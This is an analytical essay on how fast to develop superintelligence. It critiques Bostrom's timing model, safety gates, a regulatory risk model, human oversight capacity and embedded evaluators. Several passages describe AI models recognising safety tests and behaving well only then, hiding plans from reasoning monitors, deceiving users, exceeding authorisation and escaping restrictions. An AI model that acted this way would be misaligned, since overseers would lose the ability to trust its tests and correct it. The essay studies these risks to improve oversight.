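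Unequal access to the treatments matters only if it is extreme. If half of humanity got them, average life expectancy after the launch would still be 720 years, and the best wait would be about 11 months. If only one person in 68 got them, the average would be 60 years and the best wait almost 11 years. A commenter on the paper suggests that only billionaires might benefit, in which case the average would be almost the same as it is now.

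The model also treats immediate death as the worst outcome. Another commenter objects that a small group might keep control of superintelligence and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are likely, life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. He leaves more exotic possibilities out of the paper.

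Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, they could wait 50 years for safety work and run about the same risk of dying as in a wait of less than ten years now. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. He also told a commenter that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

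### A death rate that is too high

The model's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate matters more than the length of life after the launch. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying every year, starting now. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, because most people die old. In the model, 22% of those now alive die within ten years, compared with about 7% at today's death rate, or somewhat more once their ageing is counted.

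Whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die in that year, not on their average death rate over a lifetime. Using a realistic death rate raises the best wait from 8 months to roughly ten years if the starting risk is 20% and safety progress is 10%. Discounting at 3% and assuming that life after the launch is twice as good would shorten it to about two years, compared with no wait in Bostrom's version. The main idea still holds because people die while they wait, but the model overstates how many die during a short wait, which weakens its case for launching within months.

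### Leaving out everything else people care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He, for example, cares about future generations. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may accept more risk for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out concern for people who don't exist yet, and nobody can balance that concern by wanting speed on their behalf if they will never be born.

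Even a little concern for future generations can make people prefer a much longer wait. A commenter re-ran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. This would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk of extinction from 18.6% to about 6%. Because life expectancy changes so little over those years, almost any other reason to wait can justify a longer delay.

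How much people care about future generations is disputed. One commenter cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Bostrom adds that governments spend far more on the current population than on problems such as nuclear waste. Another commenter is confident that almost all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. People probably care much less about future generations than about themselves, but still enough to make a 10% sacrifice plausible.

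Häggström also accuses Bostrom of presenting reckless conclusions that he can easily disown by telling critics he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if superintelligence may arrive before the analysis from the impersonal view is published.

Bostrom gave much the reply that Häggström expected when forum commenters made similar complaints. He wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible moral outlook. He also holds that philosophers routinely work out the implications of a position without adopting it, and several of his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view.

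That is a fair defence of the calculations, and Bostrom does say that the paper implies no particular policy, but it is a weaker defence of how he presents them. In his conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view. He also sounds more certain in one version of the paper than in the other. On his own website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

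### Killing 97% to save 3%

In footnote 21, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter used this remark against him. Suppose somebody could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In the go/no-go model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Yet almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. The commenter adds that the gamble is worse than the killing if one cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, whereas the gamble would probably leave no one alive.

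Bostrom answered that the go/no-go model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations that it ignores. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, which the killing would create but launching would not.

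The commenter accepted the first point but noted that the best time to launch under the later models is often while the risk is still high, too. With a 50% starting risk and 5% safety progress, for example, the best time under the timing model is when the risk is still 32%. By the footnote's reasoning, launching then amounts to killing almost a third of humanity to give everyone else very long lives.

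Bostrom's distinction between killing and letting technology progress is less helpful if somebody controls the pace. Whoever decides to launch at a 32% risk is imposing that risk on everyone else, not just letting technology progress. The surgery analogy has the same weakness, since a patient normally decides for himself and risks only his own life. This objection shows that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify imposing the risk, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic.

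### Who gains from speed

Individuals also differ greatly from the average. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch at a 20% risk. At a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress, that person should wait only about four months. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model uses for life after a successful launch. If only years of life count, such a person gains nothing from a launch this year and should prefer to wait for as long as that death rate stays low and the launch keeps getting safer.

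Bostrom says that people who are ill, poor or miserable also have more to gain from speed, since they have less to lose and may not live long enough to see a safer launch. Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, which would make the best launch date even earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

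The effect of this extra weight depends on who counts as badly off. If the badly off are people with few years left, the old get more weight and the best wait is shorter, but if they are people who haven't yet had about 70 years of life, the young get more weight and the best wait is significantly longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that life stops being valuable at around 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but valuing the years they have left could also make them reluctant to risk those years.

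These differences also affect who should decide. Bostrom worries that if the decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never happen. Häggström worries instead that a few people will launch without asking anyone. At 58, he should gain more from speed than most people, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd.

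Polls suggest he is right about the general mood, at least in the United States. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, found in another 2025 survey that 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none at all. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These general questions don't measure how much risk people would take for a much longer life, which may be very different for an 80-year-old with cancer and a student. But if a government launched at a risk of almost 20% on the basis of Bostrom's formula, it could hardly claim that the public had agreed.

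## Advancing only when safety has been verified

Many of the Americans in that survey wanted superhuman AI delayed until somebody had proven it safe. A verification gate, like the checkpoints that Rodriguez describes, turns that condition into a rule that developers may take the next capability step only after specified evidence of safety exists. Unlike a timetable, which lets developers proceed on a set date with whatever evidence exists by then, a gate could delay them indefinitely.

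The simple timing rule shows why tying the transition to verified safety can be better than setting a date. In the example with a 1% background hazard, the transition should go ahead once the risk has fallen to 4.8%, however high it was at the start. But the wait grows from three months if the starting risk is 5% to 14 years if it is 80%. If someone can measure the risk, a decision-maker can therefore choose a good threshold without knowing how dangerous the transition is today, which they would need to know to choose a good date.

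But a gate can also be too strict. If the safety progress rate is 0.02 instead of 0.2, a gate at 4.8% would delay for 72 years a transition that currently carries a 20% risk. Because of the background hazard, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition would be 46%, compared with 80% for going ahead at once. Whoever sets the gate therefore needs some idea of how quickly safety research reduces risk.

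### What counts as evidence

The most common gates pair a capability threshold with safeguards. A company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises certain protections once a model has it. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement. A model that reaches the lower threshold, "High", needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning it could open up entirely new ways to cause severe harm, also needs them during development. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy worked much the same way.

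Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares such commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company improves through use. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, and that rough rules now would prevent more harm than rigorous ones later. This is a strong argument if AI development continues in the meantime. But if somebody can control the pace, they could wait for the rigorous rules, which by his estimate might take decades.

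*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. A developer has to show that its safeguards exist and are sufficient.

OpenAI adopted the idea in September 2026, after several of its agents escaped their restrictions. It proposed new practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the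 company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from isolated research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's own staff conduct the reviews, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

Amodei's fifth principle for legislation, blocking models whose safety lags behind their capability, would give that decision to a public authority. The authority could stop training as well as deployment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has put a weaker version into practice. It moved the initial training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if safety work falls short. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than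 a few months apart. A company that imposes this requirement only on itself can't wait much longer than that without falling behind its competitors.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could be raised as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient at each of a series of capability thresholds. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They left open who would enforce the limits.

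The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is conveniently a single number, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had earlier called on developers to agree on what monitoring improvements each threshold would require. Agreeing in advance makes it harder to lower the standard once a company has a valuable model ready.

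The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A company can't meet either condition on its own, whereas it can produce its own test results. Requiring public buy-in also addresses Häggström's objection that a few people might launch superintelligence without asking anyone. But experts who see the same evidence disagree about AI, so consensus might come years after the evidence was good enough, or never. The Statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be. If nine in ten experts had to agree, some of the most pessimistic would have to be convinced before development could proceed.

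OpenAI accepts part of the second condition. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that full recursive self-improvement should depend on safety and on "informed democratic choices". The company doesn't explain how the public would make those choices.

### Promising both safety and a deadline

A government that fears a foreign rival may want a rule that blocks any step that is too dangerous but never delays development by more than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when a regulator can guarantee both.

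His model covers the period from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, during which an index of capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1. At full speed this takes 18 months. A developer divides its compute among customers (45%), research that makes models more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). Half of the rise in $F$ happens in the last three months, because total compute doubles every six months and better models speed up capability research.

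Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, that makes every later model less dangerous. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its monthly hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state risk of having a model with capability $F$ in use, and $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the step risk, which grows with the speed of progress, $\dot F$. Adding 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard.

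The regulator first promises to cap the hazard at about 0.05 a month for three companies together. This is close to a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap each company's existential risk at, for example, 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors. The second promise is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stood still.

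Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan bases his starting value for this productivity on the AI Futures Project's guesses, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At that value, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, or 64% over a year, much faster than the 10% a year in many examples from Bostrom's model.

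Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down takes 5.8 halvings. Even with all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, because twenty times the compute produces knowledge only 2.7 times as fast. If $a$ is the true productivity as a fraction of the starting value, the time needed is at least

$$T = \frac{17.2}{a}\ \text{months}$$

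The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If $a$ is below 0.57, no rule can meet both the deadline and the ceiling. If safety research removes only 10% of the hazard a year, $a$ is about 0.1 and meeting the ceiling takes at least 14 years.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if $a$ is at least 0.69. The developer devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. At $a = 0.69$, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the starting value, 7.5 months of initial safety research is enough and the loss drops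 to 4.1%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether both promises can be kept.

A regulator can instead keep the ceiling on risk and drop the deadline, as a pure gate does. The delay is then 12 months at safety research's starting productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how developers divide their compute work more like a timetable, since they fix the delay and let the risk vary. One such rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

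Gan also calculates how the timing of safety work affects risk. A year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if early safety knowledge keeps its full value. Suppose instead that half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, and that safety research becomes three times as productive, as someone who shares Amodei's view of the weak models of 2023 might expect. It is then best to pause after about nine months, but the risk is still 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. In this scenario, the risk depends far more on whether early knowledge lasts than on when the pause happens.

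All these figures come from one scenario, and its 75% risk is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25% and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same at lower risks, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who left the ceiling at 0.05 would need less safety knowledge and could keep both promises at a lower productivity. Even so, the ceiling is a loose guarantee, because a hazard that stayed at 0.05 for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The model also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard correctly, which is the hardest part of running any gate.

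### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose that 20% of new models are unsafe, and that a gate lets through 95% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 76 safe and 6 unsafe ones pass, so a passing model has a 7% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the tests and behave well during them, 90% of them might pass, which would raise that chance to 19%, almost the same as the 20% before testing.

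| Gate | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 95% | 30% | 7% |
| The same, if unsafe models recognise half the tests and always pass those | 95% | 65% | 15% |
| The same, if they recognise most tests | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| Stricter tests | 70% | 10% | 3% |
| Stricter tests that unsafe models recognise | 70% | 66% | 19% |

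The last column depends only on the ratio between the two pass rates. A stricter gate that lowers both pass rates by the same proportion therefore adds delay without making the models that pass any safer. Errors also accumulate over a long takeoff. If ten successive models each pass with a 7% chance of being unsafe, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is just over 50%.

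Astra's rate of test recognition is close to that in the row for models that recognise half the tests. Good behaviour on a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Recognition doesn't show that Astra cheated, since a safe model may recognise a test and behave as it always does. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which they must stop.

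Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it. This check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. This problem and models' ability to recognise tests can make each other worse, because testers who look for signs of recognition in the written reasoning will miss a model that recognises a test without writing so.

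Training can cause part of this problem. If an automated grader sees the model's reasoning and penalises suspicious plans, the model may learn to omit those plans from its reasoning but still carry them out. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from graders.

Tests do catch some faults. Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. But this was an easy case because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since Altman said it wouldn't have been good for users anyway. The case doesn't show how many better-hidden faults tests miss.

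OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base. That is sensible if the further training removes the fault, but over repeated attempts, a model that still has the fault can pass a safety test by luck. If each attempt has a 30% chance of doing so, at least one of five will pass 83% of the time. Regulators should therefore ask what the developer changed after a failure, as well as whether the new version passes.

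Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They warn in Common Dreams of "a sort of safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Their own organisation's cap on monthly risk has the same weakness, since assessors would need to reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects that companies could easily game them, and worries that tests and audits won't constrain companies.

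### Making the gate harder to fool

Defenders of gates have several replies, and the most promising is to audit how a model was made. OpenAI's guidelines call for manual checks of training data, penalties when models exploit flaws in their tasks, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. Evaluators working inside the company could inspect all of this. A model can't undo a flaw in its training by behaving well during a test. Better training also reduces the share of models reaching the gate that are unsafe. If that share fell from 20% to 5%, only about 5% of the models that passed would be unsafe even if unsafe models recognised most tests, and less than 2% would be if they didn't.

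Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help catch models that behave well only in tests. Amodei counts the ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether people lose control of it. But interpretability would have to work very well. For a passing model to have only a 1% chance of being unsafe, the gate can let through only about 4% of unsafe models. If 90% of unsafe models fool the ordinary tests, interpretability must catch about 24 in 25 of those, without raising many false alarms. And if developers trained models until the alarms stopped, they might just teach them to hide the warning signs, as with written reasoning.

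For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests requiring a developer to show that its monitoring can reliably detect unsafe behaviour in a model before building a more capable one. This is easier to check than safety itself, since testers can plant known faults and count how many the monitors find.

The same method could measure how strict a whole gate is, but it needs many examples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of unsafe models pass, testers would have to run about 75 models known to be unsafe through the gate and see them all fail. They would have to create most of these models deliberately. The result would be useful only if the planted faults resembled the ones that arise by accident in stronger models.

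## Human oversight as a limit on speed

A gate applies to a model that already exists. Anyone worried about what happens while AI systems are building the model could instead call for people to understand and approve the research itself. AI research could then go no faster than people can check it.

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that people, with their tools, can meaningfully check in a given time. It limits speed more when checking makes up a larger share of research. Suppose researchers normally spend a fifth of their time checking results. If AI did everything else and the same people only checked, research could go at most five times as fast. A takeoff that covers thirty years of ordinary progress would then last at least six years, compared with 18 months in the full-speed example. The one-fifth figure is only an illustration, but some limit of this kind exists as long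 as people have to do part of the work.

A company with the capacity for oversight may not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company may skip checks to save time or money. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A target pace based on oversight would be the fastest pace at which this gap doesn't grow.

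### What people would have to check

The strictest version of human oversight, in which people review every action, is already infeasible. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 17,000 people working full-time for a month. Requiring such review would come close to banning research by agents.

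People could instead review random samples of the agents' work. The sample size depends on how rare a fault they want to detect and hardly at all on how much work the agents do, so sampling barely limits speed. If 300 randomly chosen pieces of work contain no fault, reviewers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pieces are faulty, whether the agents produced a hundred thousand pieces or ten million. But ruling out a fault that affects one piece in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews, and sampling would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage.

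In the lightest version, people approve only goals and major decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which people set the research goals, choose which findings are worth following up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. A few people can approve a great deal of work this way. At twenty times the ordinary speed, however, people who met monthly would have to judge twenty months of ordinary progress at each meeting, probably from summaries that AI systems wrote.

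A workable rule would probably require full review of changes to training, monitoring and security, and checks on only a sample of routine work. Only the full reviews would limit speed much, so the pace would depend on how many changes count as important enough to need one.

### Why a backlog appears suddenly

Suppose a team can review 100 changes a day on average. Changes arrive at random times, and some take longer to review than others. If $\lambda$ changes arrive each day, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to approval is

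$$W=\frac{1}{100-\lambda}\ \text{days}$$

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to clear one | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| More than 100 | Keeps rising | Grows without end |

In an eight-hour working day, going from 50 to 90 changes a day adds less than 40 minutes to the average delay. Going from 90 to 99 adds most of a day. A manager who watches only the delay will therefore notice little until the team is almost overloaded. If the number of changes doubles every four months, a team that is busy half the time will reach its limit in four months. Four months after that, its backlog will be growing by 100 changes a day.

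Whoever sets the pace should therefore watch how busy the reviewers are and leave them some spare time. A waiting period between models could also give them time to catch up.

A short queue doesn't prove that oversight is keeping up. If reviewers who handle 100 changes a day spend half as long on each one, they can handle 200 and the backlog disappears.

### How one company coped

Something similar happened at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's pull requests after they began using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues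 whose AI use stayed the same.

The company reached its target after ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

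Multiplying these figures together gives about a 1.7-fold increase in the number of changes that received a human comment, only slightly more than the increase in the number of reviewers. The number of changes that received no human comment roughly quadrupled. Each person's capacity for careful review hardly changed, and the company went faster by relying less on that review.

Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a substantive human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all the company's changes came back down because more changes skipped careful review.

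He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by disproportionately many bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary. But these measures miss faults that take a long time to appear, and would miss any that a model had hidden deliberately. The review figures are also simple trends from one company that gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so other companies may cope differently. Still, they show that a company can keep human review without it limiting the company's speed. A rule that only requires a person's approval would have allowed most of this.

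### How involved people still are in AI research

Anthropic also reported that human code review had become "a new bottleneck". In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If review time grew in proportion, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would now need eight. Lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges, but reviewers still have to read the additional code.

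By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. They still needed a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This need keeps researchers involved for now, but it disappears as agents improve. And someone who steps in to rescue a task isn't necessarily checking whether the agent did anything dangerous.

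Anthropic's figures from September suggest how quickly the human role can shrink. Raj reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

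An automated monitor checks all of these agents' actions before they happen and has blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for another automated review, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. About 50 a week reach a person. People will see a serious case among the rest only if something else brings it to their attention.

Companies produce nearly all of this evidence themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes their releases as patchy and voluntary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anyone using such figures to set the pace would need independent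 access to the underlying records.

### Letting AI do some of the checking

The main objection to this approach is that AI can help with the checking, so the limit isn't fixed. In the example above, people could keep up with research at five times its ordinary speed. If AI took over three-quarters of their checking, they could keep up with research at twenty times the ordinary speed. Thirty years of ordinary progress would then fit into 18 months, and the requirement would no longer slow takeoff.

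There are good reasons to expect AI to add some oversight capacity. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave extensive records and that companies can monitor them constantly, which people wouldn't accept. But AI can also reduce oversight capacity, because its results may be harder to understand and people who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

Automated review already finds faults that people miss. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company's own engineers had missed these bugs, so the help is valuable, but a check by Claude alone would have let the other two-thirds through.

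A harder problem is whether a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The company measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

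The result is impressive, but it didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People also chose the problem, wrote the scoring rules, and had correct answers to compare against. For research beyond human ability, there may be no such answers. The score also measures how well the strong model performs, not whether it would hide something from its supervisor.

Several AI checkers may not be much better than one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 scientists to compare human and AI reviews of papers in Nature journals, found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. Three reviewers who each miss 30% of serious flaws will all miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they have exactly the same blind spots.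 Making the same criticisms doesn't prove that reviewers also overlook the same flaws, but it makes this more likely, especially if the same company trained the checkers and the agents they check.

AI reviewers were more useful as an addition to human reviewers. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, and replacing one human reviewer with one AI left the panel almost as varied as before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference that provided AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI reviews had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. People kept their own judgement, but they still wrote their own reviews, so the AI couldn't save them much time.

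AI help preserves human judgement if people can verify what the AI found. A reviewer who receives a line of code and an input that makes it crash can run the code herself instead of trusting the AI. This can raise oversight capacity a lot, because finding a fault often takes much longer than confirming it. AI help replaces human judgement if the reviewer has to trust the AI's report that nothing is wrong, or if AI decides which cases she never sees. In Anthropic's monitoring, AI screens out almost all flagged transcripts, so human reviewers never see them.

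Random checks can restore part of that judgement. If people read a random 300 of the transcripts that AI had dismissed and found no serious case, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were serious. But 1% of 100,000 transcripts a week is still 1,000. So AI help can justify a faster pace where faults are common enough for people to measure how many it misses, but it justifies a much smaller increase where a single missed fault could be catastrophic.

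### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could do some of these checks. In September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how Anthropic trains its models. The evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams, according to The Indian Express. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

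Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators need more than access to a finished model. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on whether the company's monitoring covers everything. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the argument, but models' ability to recognise tests also supports it.

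Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it pays for directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that an open letter from a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties. METR is more independent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

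The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture and a few other things. METR may say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

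OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though he hopes this first phase will lead to more. He has doubts about Anthropic too, writing in his comments on Amodei's second essay that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

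The evaluators also have limited capacity. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If 30,000 agents were at work, the six METR researchers would each have 5,000 to watch. They can't review the research themselves, but they could read a random sample of the transcripts that AI dismissed, or plant faults to see how many reach a person. Six people may be enough for that if they can choose freely from the company's records, including the ones it most wants to keep secret.

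## Keeping to a speed at which institutions can adapt

Even if every AI model did what its developers intended, AI would change how people work, study, settle disputes and fight wars. Some people therefore want change to come no faster than laws, courts, companies, schools and labour markets can adapt.

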